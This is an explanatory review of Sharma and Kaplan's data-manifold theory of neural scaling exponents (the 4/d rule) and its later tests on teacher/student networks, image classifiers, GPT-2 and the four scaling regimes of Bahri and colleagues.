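# Kaplan's theoretical explanations of neural scaling exponents and how they have held up, 2020 to 2026

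## Scaling exponents and the 2020 data-manifold explanation

A neural scaling law describes how the performance of neural networks changes with their size. Performance is measured by test loss, the average error on data that the network did not see in training. When networks differ only in their number of parameters N (the numbers that training adjusts) and each has ample training data, the test loss is proportional to 1/N^α over a wide range of N. On logarithmic axes this relationship is a straight line, and the scaling exponent α is its steepness. A similar law holds for the number of training examples, D.

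The scaling exponent determines how much the loss falls as a model grows. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) trained language models on cross-entropy, a loss that is high when a model gives low probability to the word that actually comes next. It found an exponent of about 0.076 for model size, counting all parameters except the embedding parameters, which turn words into vectors. At that exponent, ten times the parameters cut the loss by about 16% (10^(−0.076) ≈ 0.84), and halving the loss takes about 9,000 times the parameters. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) compares this value with an exponent of about 0.5 for image classification, where ten times the parameters cut the loss by 68% and four times halve it.

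Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan, both physicists at Johns Hopkins University, wanted to explain why the loss follows a power law, what determines its exponent, why the law holds over so many orders of magnitude (at least five in N for language models), and where it ends. They also wanted to explain why architecture seems to matter so little. Transformers, the design behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older recurrent design, improve with size at nearly the same rate, and their losses differ only by a constant factor. Sharma and Kaplan attributed all of this to the geometry of the data. How far their explanation applies to language remained unclear for years. As late as February 2026, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues wrote in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that no existing theory could predict the exponents of any modern language model.

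### The data manifold

A 32-by-32-pixel colour image is a list of 3,072 numbers, but hardly any such list looks like a photograph. Sharma and Kaplan start from the widespread belief that a trained network maps its inputs onto a surface of far fewer dimensions, the data manifold, and keeps only the features that matter for its task. The intrinsic dimension d is the number of independent directions in which one can move on that surface. *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2022), the journal version of the paper, gives the example of points spread over a sphere, where each point has three coordinates but the surface has only two dimensions. Principal component analysis, which counts the straight-line directions in which data vary, would return three.

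The manifold depends on the task as well as the data. A classifier needs only the features that separate its classes, and a language model needs only those that help predict the next word. Because the raw inputs alone don't determine the manifold's dimension d, Sharma and Kaplan estimate it from the distances between neighbouring points in a trained network's last hidden layer.

### Deriving the 4/d rule

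Let the unit cube in d dimensions represent the manifold, and let f be the function the network has to reproduce. With unlimited data, only the network's size limits the fit. Dividing the cube into cells of side s gives N = s^(−d) cells.

The simplest fit assigns one constant to each cell, using N parameters. Suppose f is Lipschitz, meaning that its value changes by at most λ times the distance moved. The error inside a cell is at most about λs√d, so the squared error is at most about λ²ds². Since s = N^(−1/d), the loss falls at least as fast as N^(−2/d).

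ReLU networks can do better. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative input and the input itself otherwise, so a network of such units computes a piecewise linear function. In each cell a linear piece can match both the value and the slope of f. What it misses is the curvature, and if the second derivatives of f are bounded, this leaves an error of order s². Squaring it gives

loss ∝ s⁴ = N^(−4/d), and so α = 4/d.

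A linear piece in d dimensions has d + 1 coefficients instead of one, which changes the constant factor but not the exponent. The error is second order in s, so squaring it gives the 4 in 4/d. If the loss is |error|^p instead, it scales as s^(2p) and the exponent becomes 2p/d. Sharma and Kaplan caution that for large p, the fit inside each cell would use many parameters.

Classifiers and language models train on cross-entropy, which requires one more step in the argument. Let f_i be the true probability of outcome i and f_i + δ_i the network's estimate. Cross-entropy equals the entropy of the true distribution, which no model can reduce, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over i of f_i log(f_i / (f_i + δ_i)). Expanding the logarithm for small δ_i gives first-order terms that add up to −Σδ_i, which is zero because both sets of probabilities sum to one. The leading remaining term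 is ½Σδ_i²/f_i, which is again a squared error. If the network's raw outputs, from which it computes the probabilities, are piecewise linear, δ_i is of order s² and the divergence is of order s⁴. Cross-entropy therefore approaches the entropy of the true distribution with the same exponent, 4/d.

At d = 8, the rule gives α = 0.5. Halving the side of every cell takes 2^8 = 256 times the parameters and cuts the loss 16-fold. At d = 53, the rule gives α ≈ 0.075, close to the value for language models, and the same 16-fold cut takes 2^53 times the parameters, about 9 × 10^15. Sharma and Kaplan think this explains why power laws hold over such a wide range of N. Performance should change smoothly when the resolution changes by a factor of about two, and in high dimensions that change spans an enormous range of N.

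The s² estimate comes from an expansion that is valid for small cells, but dividing a 53-dimensional cube into a billion equal cells leaves each one about two-thirds as wide as the cube. For dimensions as high as those of language, the grid is better taken as a heuristic than as a description of what the network does. Sharma and Kaplan call the step from the toy model to real networks conjectural.

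### A lower bound on α

The derivation gives an upper bound on the loss, and so a lower bound on what α should be. The bound becomes an estimate when f is generic, meaning it depends on all d directions without any particularly simple structure. A function with special structure can be much easier to fit.

The full rule is that α is at least 4/d, with equality in the generic case. It can be larger when, for example, a function of nine variables is the sum of one function of the first three and another of the remaining six. The manifold has nine dimensions, so 4/d is about 0.44. But a network can model the two functions in separate blocks and add the results in its last layer. The six-dimensional part then improves more slowly and dominates the loss, so α should be 4/6, or about 0.67.

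A measured dimension well below 4/α would therefore count against the theory, while one well above 4/α is compatible with the inequality. Sharma and Kaplan offer two further reasons why a measurement might be too high. There may be no single layer in which the network has compressed all of the data, and architectures with units other than ReLUs, such as transformers, may overlay several manifolds. Each reason is plausible, but together they allow the theory to accommodate a wide range of high measurements. The informative tests are those in which the experimenter knows that the function is generic.

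### Do N parameters give N pieces?

The derivation takes the number of cells to be proportional to the number of parameters, N. This is not obvious, because a deep ReLU network can compute a function with far more linear pieces than the network has parameters. Sharma and Kaplan argue in a footnote that the network cannot adjust those pieces independently because it has only N degrees of freedom, so they expect N to determine its effective capacity.

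Approximation theory supports this for some networks and not for others. Yarotsky (2018), in *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks*, studied how well a network with N weights can fit the hardest function in a class, measuring the error at the worst point instead of on average. For Lipschitz functions, the error falls as N^(−1/d) in networks of constant depth. The construction is close to the toy model. It places a tent-shaped spike at each grid point, computes each spike in its own small block, and multiplies it by the value of f at that point. The blocks run in parallel, so adding grid points makes the network wider but not deeper, and the number of weights grows in proportion to the number of grid points.

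Yarotsky also proved that very deep networks can reach N^(−2/d). In these networks, a single weight holds a long string of digits that encodes the fine detail of f across a patch of the cube, and a deep, narrow part of the network extracts the digits one after another. This requires a depth that grows almost in proportion to N and weights that depend discontinuously on f.

Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk (2019), in *The phase diagram of approximation rates for deep neural networks*, extended the result to functions of any smoothness r (roughly, r bounded derivatives). The attainable error ranges from N^(−r/d) to N^(−2r/d), and networks whose weights vary continuously with the target function f cannot beat the slower rate. Sharma and Kaplan's derivation has r = 2, so the squared error has an exponent of 4/d for comparatively shallow networks, whose depth grows no faster than log N, and up to 8/d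 for very deep ones. The footnote's argument from degrees of freedom therefore fails for ReLU networks in general, because one weight of high enough precision can store as much information as many less precise weights.

In October 2026, Nagler's *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks* settled the exact approximation rate for fully connected networks with bounded weights. For width w, the worst-case error is of order (w² × depth² × log w)^(−r/d), and letting the weights grow as a power of the width does not improve this rate. Such a network has about w² × depth parameters, so at fixed depth and r = 2 the squared error falls as N^(−4/d), apart from a logarithmic factor. If width and depth grow in proportion, the exponent rises from 4/d to 16/(3d), or about 5.3/d.

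So 4/d is the correct worst-case exponent for networks that grow only in width, and deeper networks could in principle do better. But these theorems show only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. Gradient descent changes weights in small steps, so it seems unlikely to learn an encoding in which the low-order digits of one number describe a whole region of the data. The 4/d rule holds only if trained networks stay in the slower, continuous regime, which has to be tested by experiment.

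### Precursors

Sharma and Kaplan claim little novelty for the geometry, which they describe as "textbook" material from regression and density estimation. Statisticians have long known that the error of nonparametric regression, which assumes no fixed formula for the function, falls very slowly when there are many input variables. Bickel and Li (2007), in *Local polynomial regression on unknown manifolds*, showed that the rate depends on the dimension of the manifold on which the inputs lie. Their method fits a linear function to the examples within a distance h of a point. Curvature causes an error of order h², and noise in the data adds a variance of order 1/(D h^d). The best choice of h balances the two and gives a squared error of order D^(−4/(4+d)). The 4 in the numerator has the same origin as in the 4/d rule. The additional 4 in the denominator comes from the need to average out noise,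 which Sharma and Kaplan avoid by assuming unlimited data. The method does not need to estimate the manifold: "We can unwittingly take advantage of low dimensional structure without knowing it."

Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019), in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, studied models that predict from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. In these models, the exponent for dataset size D depends on the smoothness of the target function and the effective dimension d of the data, because the distance from a point to its nearest training example shrinks as D^(−1/d). They also noted that the typical error falls faster than the worst-case error, which is another reason to treat a worst-case exponent as a minimum.

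Sharma and Kaplan extended the argument to the size of trained neural networks and measured d from the network's own representation of the data. They point out that without such a separate measurement, the theory would be tautological for real data, since one could always define d as 4/α.

### The five predictions

Sharma and Kaplan drew five testable claims from the theory.

1. The exponent is inversely proportional to d. For ReLU networks with squared-error or cross-entropy loss it is at least 4/d, and about 4/d in the generic case.
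2. The logarithm of the largest size at which the power law still holds grows in proportion to d. If the law ends when the loss c/N^(4/d) reaches some fixed level ℓ, such as the noise in the data, that size is (c/ℓ)^(d/4).
3. Architecture affects the exponent only through d. The best architectures should be those that represent the data in the fewest dimensions, and they should gain the most from growing.
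4. Networks of every size within the range of the power law map the data to a manifold of the same dimension. Otherwise the exponent would drift as N grows.
5. If the data manifold is a product of independent parts and the loss is a sum over them, the dimension of the largest part replaces the total dimension in the formula.

The third claim is the most ambitious, because it would let researchers use d to rank architectures before scaling them up. Sharma and Kaplan also give it the least direct support. They cite earlier findings that better image classifiers have smaller d and that LSTMs and transformers have similar exponents, but they did not measure α and d together across architectures. In the 2022 journal version, they keep the theory unchanged, describe the other four predictions as verified by experiment, and leave this one to future work.

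## Tests of the 4/d rule in small networks, image classifiers and GPT-2, 2020 to 2023

Testing the 4/d rule requires separate measurements of α and d, and d is much the harder of the two to measure.

### Measuring d from nearest neighbours

Sharma and Kaplan mostly used a method that Elena Facco and colleagues introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018). It uses only the distances from each data point to its nearest neighbour (r₁) and second-nearest neighbour (r₂).

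Suppose the points lie at random on a d-dimensional surface, with constant density at least as far out as the second neighbour. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius r₂. The ratio r₂/r₁ exceeds a value μ only if the nearest neighbour lies within r₂/μ of the point, and a ball of that radius has μ^(−d) of the larger ball's volume. Hence

probability that r₂/r₁ is at most μ = 1 − μ^(−d).

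The result no longer depends on the density. To estimate d, one computes the ratio for every point, ranks the ratios to get the observed probability F(μ), and plots −log(1 − F) against log μ. The slope of the line is d.

The method becomes less reliable as d grows. Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface, so the two neighbours are almost equally far away. The median ratio of their distances is 2^(1/d), which is 1.09 at d = 8 and 1.008 at d = 90, so slight curvature or unevenness in the data can distort the estimate. The neighbours also stop being close. Multiplying the number of points by 12,000 shortens the typical distance to a neighbour by a factor of 3.2 at d = 8, but only 1.1 at d = 90.

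On artificial data of 2 to 128 dimensions, Sharma and Kaplan found the method fairly accurate up to about d = 20. Beyond that, it underestimated d for points in a cube, where edges and corners leave some points with fewer neighbours. On a torus, which has no edges, it stayed reasonably accurate even near d = 100. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ranks the method among the best but also warns that it tends to underestimate high dimensions. According to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), the sample size it needs grows exponentially with d, so high estimates are best read as lower bounds.

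### Networks that imitate other networks

The cleanest tests are teacher/student experiments, in which one network generates the data and another learns to imitate it. Sharma and Kaplan used a teacher with 20 inputs, two hidden layers of 600 units and random weights. They set all but k of the inputs to zero, varying k from 2 to 19. The students were ReLU networks with roughly 1,000 to 10,000 parameters. Each student trained on a continuous supply of new random inputs, so only its size limited the fit. Sharma and Kaplan then estimated d from 12,000 activation vectors (lists of unit outputs) in the student's last hidden layer.

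If the rule holds with equality, 4/α should match d. Some of the results under cross-entropy were:

| Active inputs | 4/α | Measured d |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.89 | 1.89 |
| 3 | 2.21 | 2.94 |
| 5 | 4.42 | 4.51 |
| 8 | 6.59 | 7.36 |
| 12 | 9.97 | 10.51 |
| 15 | 11.72 | 12.13 |
| 19 | 13.28 | 13.74 |

Across all the teachers, the best-fitting line was d = 4.08/α for cross-entropy and d = 3.9/α + 0.71 for squared error. Both slopes are close to the predicted 4. This is the strongest evidence for the rule, because α and d were measured separately and both varied about sevenfold or more in the squared-error runs.

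The teacher with two inputs is an exception, with an α of about 1.0 where the rule requires at least 2.1. Under squared error, a two-input teacher gave 4/α = 2.06, close to the prediction, so the shortfall probably came from training rather than the geometry of the data.

The exponent matched the number of active inputs less well. Under cross-entropy, a plot of that number against 1/α had a slope of about 5.5 instead of 4 (Sharma and Kaplan report both 5.6 and 5.48). This matters because the experimenter controls the number of inputs. Sharma and Kaplan suggest that the neighbour method underestimates d near the edges of the input cube, and that random teachers don't depend on all their inputs in a complicated enough way.

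To test the second explanation, they generated 5,000 teachers, measured how well a straight line fitted each one's output along each input direction, and kept the least linear teachers. With these, the slope fell to 4.61, closing more than half of the gap. Part of the improvement may have come from using fewer inputs, since the selected teachers had at most nine and the mismatch in the first experiment was worst for the largest numbers of inputs.

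The edge effect is harder to dismiss, and Sharma and Kaplan concede that the resulting errors in d might favour their theory. Sparse regions of the manifold lower the estimate of d, which raises the predicted α. These regions also need less precise modelling, which could raise the measured α. The two values would then agree more closely than they should.

The prediction that networks of different sizes share the same d held to within about 10%, with d rising slowly from the smallest student networks to the largest.

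### Sums of functions, other losses and the end of the power law

Sharma and Kaplan tested whether the highest-dimensional part of a sum of independent functions sets the exponent. They built the sums from vetted teacher networks with three inputs (measured d = 2.98) and six inputs (d = 5.31). When a sum had several parts with the same number of inputs, they used a different teacher for each so that the student networks could not exploit an exact repetition.

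With two three-input parts, 4/α was 2.46 and the measured dimension of the whole was 5.52. Adding a third three-input part raised the measured dimension of the whole to 7.29, but 4/α was still only 2.66. With one three-input and one six-input part, 4/α was 5.76 and the measured dimension of the whole was 7.86. In all three cases, 4/α was within 18% of the largest part's dimension and well below that of the whole, which a simple correlation between α and total dimension would not have predicted.

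In another experiment, they replaced squared error with |error|^p for powers p between 1 and 5, keeping d at about 7. The exponent α followed the predicted 2p/d. Any theory in which errors shrink at the same rate everywhere would make α proportional to p, so only the factor 2/d tests the piecewise linear fit.

The test of where the power law ends is much weaker. The teachers' data contain no noise to end it, so Sharma and Kaplan picked an arbitrary loss of 0.006 and calculated the network size at which each fitted curve reached it. For the easier teachers, that size was smaller than any network they had trained, so they had to extrapolate. At d = 4, their cross-entropy fit implies a network of about 12 parameters.

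If α ≈ 4/d and the curves start at similar heights, the predicted link between d and the logarithm of the size at which a power law should end follows almost by arithmetic. The calculation therefore adds little to the measurements of α. Sharma and Kaplan also recorded the sizes at which the power laws did end. Between d = 4 and d = 14, these grew about 5-fold under cross-entropy, while the calculated sizes grew 90-fold. Sharma and Kaplan attribute the observed endings to failures of optimisation, perhaps related to numerical precision, so the slower growth doesn't refute the prediction, which remains essentially untested.

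### Image classifiers

To test the rule on real data, Sharma and Kaplan took a small convolutional network (a standard design for images) from a TensorFlow tutorial and varied only its width. Their networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, had about 5,400 to 70,000 parameters. They used smaller networks for handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and house numbers (SVHN).

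| Dataset | 4/α from test loss | 4/α from training loss | Measured d |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 17.83 | 14.19 | 17.04 |
| MNIST | 5.95 | 6.59 | 9.38 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10.67 | 12.03 | 9.92 |
| SVHN | 10.71 | 9.76 | 11.43 |

The CIFAR-10 test loss matches the rule to within 5%, but the test is less precise than that. The derivation assumes unlimited data, whereas even the smallest of these networks overfitted, doing better on their training images than on new ones. Sharma and Kaplan stopped training each network when its test loss was lowest, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. The estimate of d also depends on how many neighbours the method uses. For one CIFAR-10 network, it fell from 17.1 with two neighbours to 12.6 with 128. A safer conclusion is that 4/α and d both lie between about 12 and 18.

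The other three datasets gave less clear power laws. Fashion-MNIST and SVHN fit the rule about as well as CIFAR-10 did. On MNIST, α was about 0.67 and 4/d was 0.43, which satisfies the inequality α ≥ 4/d but not the approximate equality α ≈ 4/d. Digits may be easier to classify than a generic function of nine variables, though nobody predicted this before the measurement.

Sharma and Kaplan also point to published results for stronger CIFAR-10 classifiers, with an exponent of about 0.5 for the error rate and a dimension of about 8. These values fit the 4/d rule and the prediction that better architectures have a smaller d and a larger α. But the two values come from separate papers that used different networks, and Sharma and Kaplan say they cannot compare them cleanly.

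### GPT-2

Language models allowed a test at much higher dimension, since α ≈ 0.076 makes 4/α about 53. Sharma and Kaplan measured d in the smallest version (117 million parameters) of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They ran 10,000 separate texts through it and recorded the activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of each. They relied on the final layer because the model uses its activations at each token for a single prediction, while activations in earlier layers also feed into predictions for later tokens.

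The neighbour method gave d ≈ 140. A related method, which finds the d that makes the observed distances most likely, gave lower values, and Sharma and Kaplan concluded only that d is above 90. In the first attention layer, where the transformer first combines information from different tokens, d was between 50 and 80, which would have fit the 4/d rule's prediction of 53 well. They didn't count this as support for the rule, because that layer doesn't isolate the features relevant to the next token.

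The estimate of d also depended heavily on which points Sharma and Kaplan sampled. It was only about 7 for the 1,024 tokens of a single continuous passage. They take this as a strong sign that the data manifold has different structure at different scales, and that the single fixed dimension assumed by the 4/d rule may not describe it well.

They suggested that the gap between 53 and 90 or more might have the same causes they had already given for high measurements, namely special structure in the data and a transformer's mixing of several manifolds. They added that the theory may be too simple in some other way. They had no evidence to choose among these explanations, and wrote that finding α ≈ 4/d "would have been more exciting".

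GPT-2 satisfies α ≥ 4/d, but the bound is loose. At d = 90, it allows halving the loss to take up to about 6 million times as many parameters, whereas the measured exponent implies about 9,000 times as many. Any d above 53 would have satisfied the inequality, and since the neighbour method tends to underestimate high dimensions, the true gap may be wider. With the single-passage value of d = 7, the inequality would fail badly. The measurement shows that text has a high dimension and a small exponent, as the theory predicts, but it does not confirm the formula connecting them.

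Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, was somewhat more favourable in the Alignment Newsletter's *Theoretical models that predict scaling laws*. He was unsure whether the teacher/student results would carry over to real tasks, and called the more realistic experiments "less clean" but supportive overall. That assessment seems fair for the image classifiers but too favourable for GPT-2.

### Tests by other researchers

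*A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) takes a different approach, using artificial data whose variance falls off as a power law across principal components. In its experiments, the intrinsic dimension was inversely proportional to the exponent of that power law and did not depend on the total number of components. This supports the general idea that a small exponent goes with a high dimension, but it does not test the 4 because it leaves the constant of proportionality open.

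In *Precision Machine Learning*, Michaud, Liu and Tegmark (2022) studied functions whose structure is known exactly, using formulas from the Feynman Lectures on Physics. They compared ReLU networks with simplex interpolation, a classical method that divides the input space into triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents and fits a linear function in each. They increased data and parameters together and reported the root-mean-square error, for which the predicted exponent is 2/d instead of 4/d.

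Simplex interpolation followed the prediction closely, with d equal to the number of inputs, so the geometry behind the rule is sound for a method that divides the space in this way. Networks, at least while small, often did better on formulas with many inputs. Their exponent depended on the largest number of variables that the formula combines at any one step, which was typically two. For example, the product x₁x₂x₃ has three inputs but can be computed by multiplying two numbers at a time. The squared-error exponent for such a formula is 4/2 = 2, however many inputs it has.

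To check this explanation, Michaud and colleagues built networks with a separate block for each step of the formula. These improved with size in much the same way as ordinary networks and performed slightly better, as one would expect if the ordinary networks had found the same structure on their own. The finding extends Sharma and Kaplan's result for sums to functions that apply one step after another. It is consistent with the rule, which allows a larger α for functions with special structure, but it limits the rule's usefulness. The exponent predicted from the number of inputs can be far too low, and the relevant structure is rarely known in advance for real data.

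Other results in the same paper are harder to reconcile with the theory. Networks did worse than simplex interpolation on problems with one or two inputs, and large networks also did worse on problems with more inputs. In the one-input case, Michaud and colleagues could show that the gap came entirely from training, because a ReLU network can represent any piecewise linear function of one variable with one unit per corner.

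They found an even clearer case in the formula x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃. A network with 12 smooth hidden units can represent it almost perfectly, yet trained networks had errors at least ten orders of magnitude above the best attainable. Their loss still fell smoothly as network size increased, so a smooth decline with size is not enough to show that limited resolution is the cause.

In *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling*, Liu and Tegmark (2023) tested the rule on a function of one variable, y = x². They trained networks with one hidden layer, using widths from 10 to 50 and taking the median loss of 1,000 networks at each width. The number of parameters in these networks is proportional to the width, so with d = 1 the rule predicts α = 4. For ReLU networks, the exponent was 4 at first but soon fell to 1 as width increased. For networks using SiLU, a smooth version of ReLU, it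 was 1 throughout.

The ReLU result contradicts the rule as a claim about trained networks of every size, because α falls below the supposed minimum even though the function is smooth and its dimension is known. The result is still consistent with the approximation argument, since wider networks could represent a better fit than the one training finds. The SiLU result is a reason not to apply the rule to architectures with smooth units, but it doesn't refute the rule, which covers only ReLU networks.

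The slowdown may matter less in high dimensions. If the loss contains one term that falls as N^(−4/d) and another that falls as 1/N, the term that falls more slowly dominates in large networks. In networks with one hidden layer, this is the 1/N term when d is below 4 and the N^(−4/d) term when d is above 4. If so, the failure of the 4/d rule would be visible in networks fitted to y = x² but not in those trained on images or text, where d is higher.

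Liu and Tegmark proposed that a wide network contains many small subnetworks, or "lottery tickets", that each fit the function fairly well. Averaging n independent fits divides the squared error by n, which would explain an exponent of 1. In support, they found that a network of width 20 or 40 did about as well as two combined networks of half the width. But the tickets they extracted were highly correlated. A network of width 10 seemed to contain one independent ticket, and a network of width 50 only three. For some other functions, including x⁴, the loss levelled off instead of continuing to fall as 1/N.

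Liu and Tegmark noted that if depth grows in proportion to width, a loss proportional to 1/width gives α = 1/3, close to the 0.34 that Hoffmann and colleagues reported for language models in 2022. They left open whether the match was a coincidence. In a note at the head of the paper, they now call their theory "questionable" but say that the empirical results still stand. The exponent of 1 therefore needs another explanation. One candidate is the theory of very wide networks, in which corrections to the infinite-width limit shrink as 1/width. Bahri, Dyer, Kaplan, Lee and Sharma had included this theory in their account of scaling in 2021.

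## The four regimes of "Explaining Neural Scaling Laws" and their tests, 2021 to 2025

Sharma and Kaplan's derivation covers a model that grows while its data are unlimited. To cover the other cases, they wrote *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) with three Google researchers, Yasaman Bahri, Ethan Dyer and Jaehoon Lee. The paper distinguishes four regimes according to whether the model or the dataset grows and how large the other is. It was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024.

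| What grows | Other resource effectively unlimited (resolution-limited) | Other resource small and fixed (variance-limited) |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples, D | Exponent proportional to 1/d | Exponent 1 in D |
| Model size | Exponent proportional to 1/d | Exponent 1 in width w, so 1/2 in parameters N for deep networks |

In the resolution-limited regimes, the growing resource limits performance because it determines how finely the model can divide the data manifold. In the variance-limited regimes, the fixed resource limits performance, so the loss levels off at a value that depends on that resource. The exponent of 1 describes only how fast the loss approaches this plateau. Bahri and colleagues regard the resolution-limited regimes as closer to how people train networks in practice.

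### Why the variance-limited exponent is 1

Consider a small network and a growing dataset. The training set is a random sample, so the gradient computed from it differs from the gradient over all possible data by a random amount of order 1/√D. This shifts the trained weights by some δ of the same order. Around the weights θ that unlimited data would give, the test loss is

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + L′(θ)δ + ½L″(θ)δ².

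When the loss is averaged over many training sets, the positive and negative shifts in the linear term cancel, except for a remainder of order 1/D. The quadratic term is proportional to the variance of δ, which is also of order 1/D. The excess loss therefore falls as 1/D for any data or architecture, if training approaches its limit smoothly. For networks trained on small random batches, Bahri and colleagues offer this as an argument, not a proof.

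The argument for width is similar. If a very wide network starts from random weights and trains in small steps, it behaves like a linear model built on a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel. Two inputs are similar under this kernel if small changes to the weights affect the network's outputs for them in similar ways. At finite width w, the random initial weights make the predictions fluctuate around those of the infinite-width model with a variance of order 1/w, so the excess loss falls as 1/w.

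In a deep network, each layer connects w units to w others, so at fixed depth the number of parameters N grows as w², and 1/w scaling means an exponent of 1/2 in N. The exponent in N is 1 for linear models, which have one parameter per feature, and for networks with a single hidden layer, such as those in which Liu and Tegmark found an exponent of 1 for y = x².

### Nearest neighbours and the resolution-limited exponent

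A model with far more parameters than training examples can fit every example exactly. Its error on a new input x then depends on the distance to the nearest training example, x̂. With D examples spread over a d-dimensional manifold, this distance is typically of order D^(−1/d). Let f be the learned function and F the true one, and suppose that their values change by at most K_f and K_F times the distance moved. Since f and F agree at x̂,

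|f(x) − F(x)| ≤ (K_f + K_F) |x − x̂|.

Bahri and colleagues prove that if the loss in turn grows at most in proportion to the error, it falls at least as fast as D^(−1/d). They prove the same bound with N in place of D for a function that agrees with F at N points.

The step from this bound to the 4/d rule is an argument rather than a proof. Near a training example, the loss grows as some power n of the distance, so the average loss falls as D^(−n/d). Because the loss is at its minimum on the training example, n is at least 2. For an accurate piecewise linear fit, n is at least 4, for the same reason as in the 2020 derivation. At d = 8, the proved exponent is 0.125, so halving the loss could take 256 times the data, while the estimated exponent of 0.5 would require four times the data.

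Both versions also assume that the learned function stays smooth as D grows. If a network fits additional examples by becoming more jagged, K_f grows and the bound weakens. The labels must also be noise-free, since a model that reproduces noisy labels exactly reproduces their errors. With noise, the exponent of Bickel and Li's method is only 0.33 at d = 8.

### The kernel version

For linear models, including networks in the infinite-width limit, one can calculate the loss directly. A kernel splits functions into independent patterns, its eigenfunctions, and gives each an eigenvalue λ_i. Patterns with large eigenvalues are the easiest to learn. Bahri and colleagues assume that λ_i = i^(−(1+α_K)), and that the target function is a random mixture that favours no pattern over another. With D examples, the model learns roughly the first D patterns, and the loss is what remains:

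loss ∝ Σ_{i>D} i^(−(1+α_K)) ≈ D^(−α_K)/α_K.

With unlimited data and only N features, the sum starts after N instead, and the loss falls as N^(−α_K). This shortcut is accurate only when α_K is large. Bahri and colleagues derive the same exponent for the general case with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics.

The smoothness of the kernel links α_K to the dimension d. On a d-dimensional torus, for example, the patterns are waves. If the kernel has t continuous derivatives, the eigenvalue of a wave of frequency k is at most of order k^(−(d+t)). About k^d waves have frequencies up to k, so the i-th wave has a frequency of about i^(1/d) and an eigenvalue of at most about i^(−(1+t/d)). Hence α_K is at least t/d, and Bahri and colleagues expect a generic kernel to come close to this minimum. Similar bounds hold on other manifolds.

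This derivation supports an exponent proportional to 1/d, but the numerator is now t, the smoothness of the kernel. The exponent equals 4/d only if t = 4, so the kernel calculation does not independently derive the 4/d rule.

It does yield a new prediction, which Bahri and colleagues call duality. Training on D examples restricts a linear model to D points of the input space, and giving it N features restricts it to part of a larger pool of features. Swapping the two restrictions turns the formula for one loss into the formula for the other, so the exponents for data and model size must be equal. To check this, they trained linear classifiers on features from EfficientNet-B5, an image network already trained on another dataset. The loss fell the same way whether they added examples or features.

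The assumption about the target function is harder to justify for real labels. In their supplement, Bahri and colleagues report that real labels spread evenly over the patterns only for the best-performing features they tried. Models with fixed features also had much smaller exponents on real labels than either the same models on artificial labels or fully trained networks. A kernel fixed before training therefore does not explain how quickly real networks improve.

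### Tests of the four regimes

To test the variance-limited exponent for data, Bahri and colleagues trained networks with about 1,000 parameters on standard image datasets. Most of the networks had three layers of eight units, and they shrank the images to keep the first layer small. To test the exponent for width, they trained networks with 64 to 11,585 units per layer on only 100 examples. The exponents were close to 1 across datasets, architectures and loss functions.

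This is good evidence for the theory in the conditions it describes, but those conditions were favourable. Every training step used the whole training set and a small learning rate, as in the derivation. In the width experiments, the researchers also estimated each network's infinite-width loss from a linearised copy of the network and subtracted it. These experiments therefore measured how quickly networks come to resemble their linear approximations. Under less favourable conditions the exponents could move away from 1, as they did for the EfficientNet features with little regularisation (a penalty on large weights), perhaps because the loss peaks where D equals N.

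"Explaining Neural Scaling Laws" tested the resolution-limited data exponent in teacher/student experiments with two to nine inputs. The students had two hidden layers of 192 units, and only the size of the training set varied. The exponents closely matched 4/d, as did those for model size in a repeat of Sharma and Kaplan's experiment. Here d was the number of inputs, not a value measured from the trained network. The experiments also left out teachers with 10 to 19 inputs, for which the number of inputs had predicted the exponent poorly in 2020.

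The 4/d rule did less well on real images. Bahri and colleagues compared data exponents with nearest-neighbour estimates of d for a four-layer convolutional network and a Wide ResNet, a much stronger image classifier. They describe the relationship as "less clear" than in the teacher/student experiments. Extending the theory from model size to data therefore gave 4/d a second confirmation in controlled experiments, but no convincing one on natural data.

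The researchers also merged the 100 classes of the CIFAR-100 photographs into fewer, broader categories, which changed the loss but not its exponent. When they added random noise to the CIFAR-10 images, the exponent changed markedly. They infer that networks mostly learn the structure of the images, largely independently of the labels.

This is hard to reconcile with Sharma and Kaplan's view that the manifold contains only the features a task requires, since a coarser task should need fewer of them. Both could hold if telling animals from vehicles takes much the same features as telling one animal from another. Noise adds directions in which images can vary, so under the theory its effect would come from a change in d, but the experiment measured only the exponent, not d.

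For Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, the data exponent rose with width and then leveled off, as one would expect if the narrow networks were too small for data to be the only bottleneck. Depth had only a mild effect.

### Between the regimes

Each regime takes one resource to an extreme, which leaves open where one regime ends and another begins. Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022), in *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, asked how much data a network of a given width can use before its finite width limits its performance. They trained ReLU networks to reproduce polynomials, with 20 random training sets and 20 random initialisations for each setting. They used the variation between initialisations to measure how much of the error came from finite width.

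For this task, the error of an infinitely wide network falls as D^(−2), and finite width adds a variance of order 1/w. The two are equal when

D^(−2) ≈ 1/w, so D ≈ √w.

Beyond that point, more data no longer reduces the main source of error. The experiments confirmed that the onset, measured as the sample size at which variation between initialisations accounts for half of the error, grows with the square root of the network's width. Ignoring the constant factor, a network of width 1,000 reaches this point after about 32 examples. Averaging the predictions of 20 networks removed much of the excess error, as expected if random initialisation caused it.

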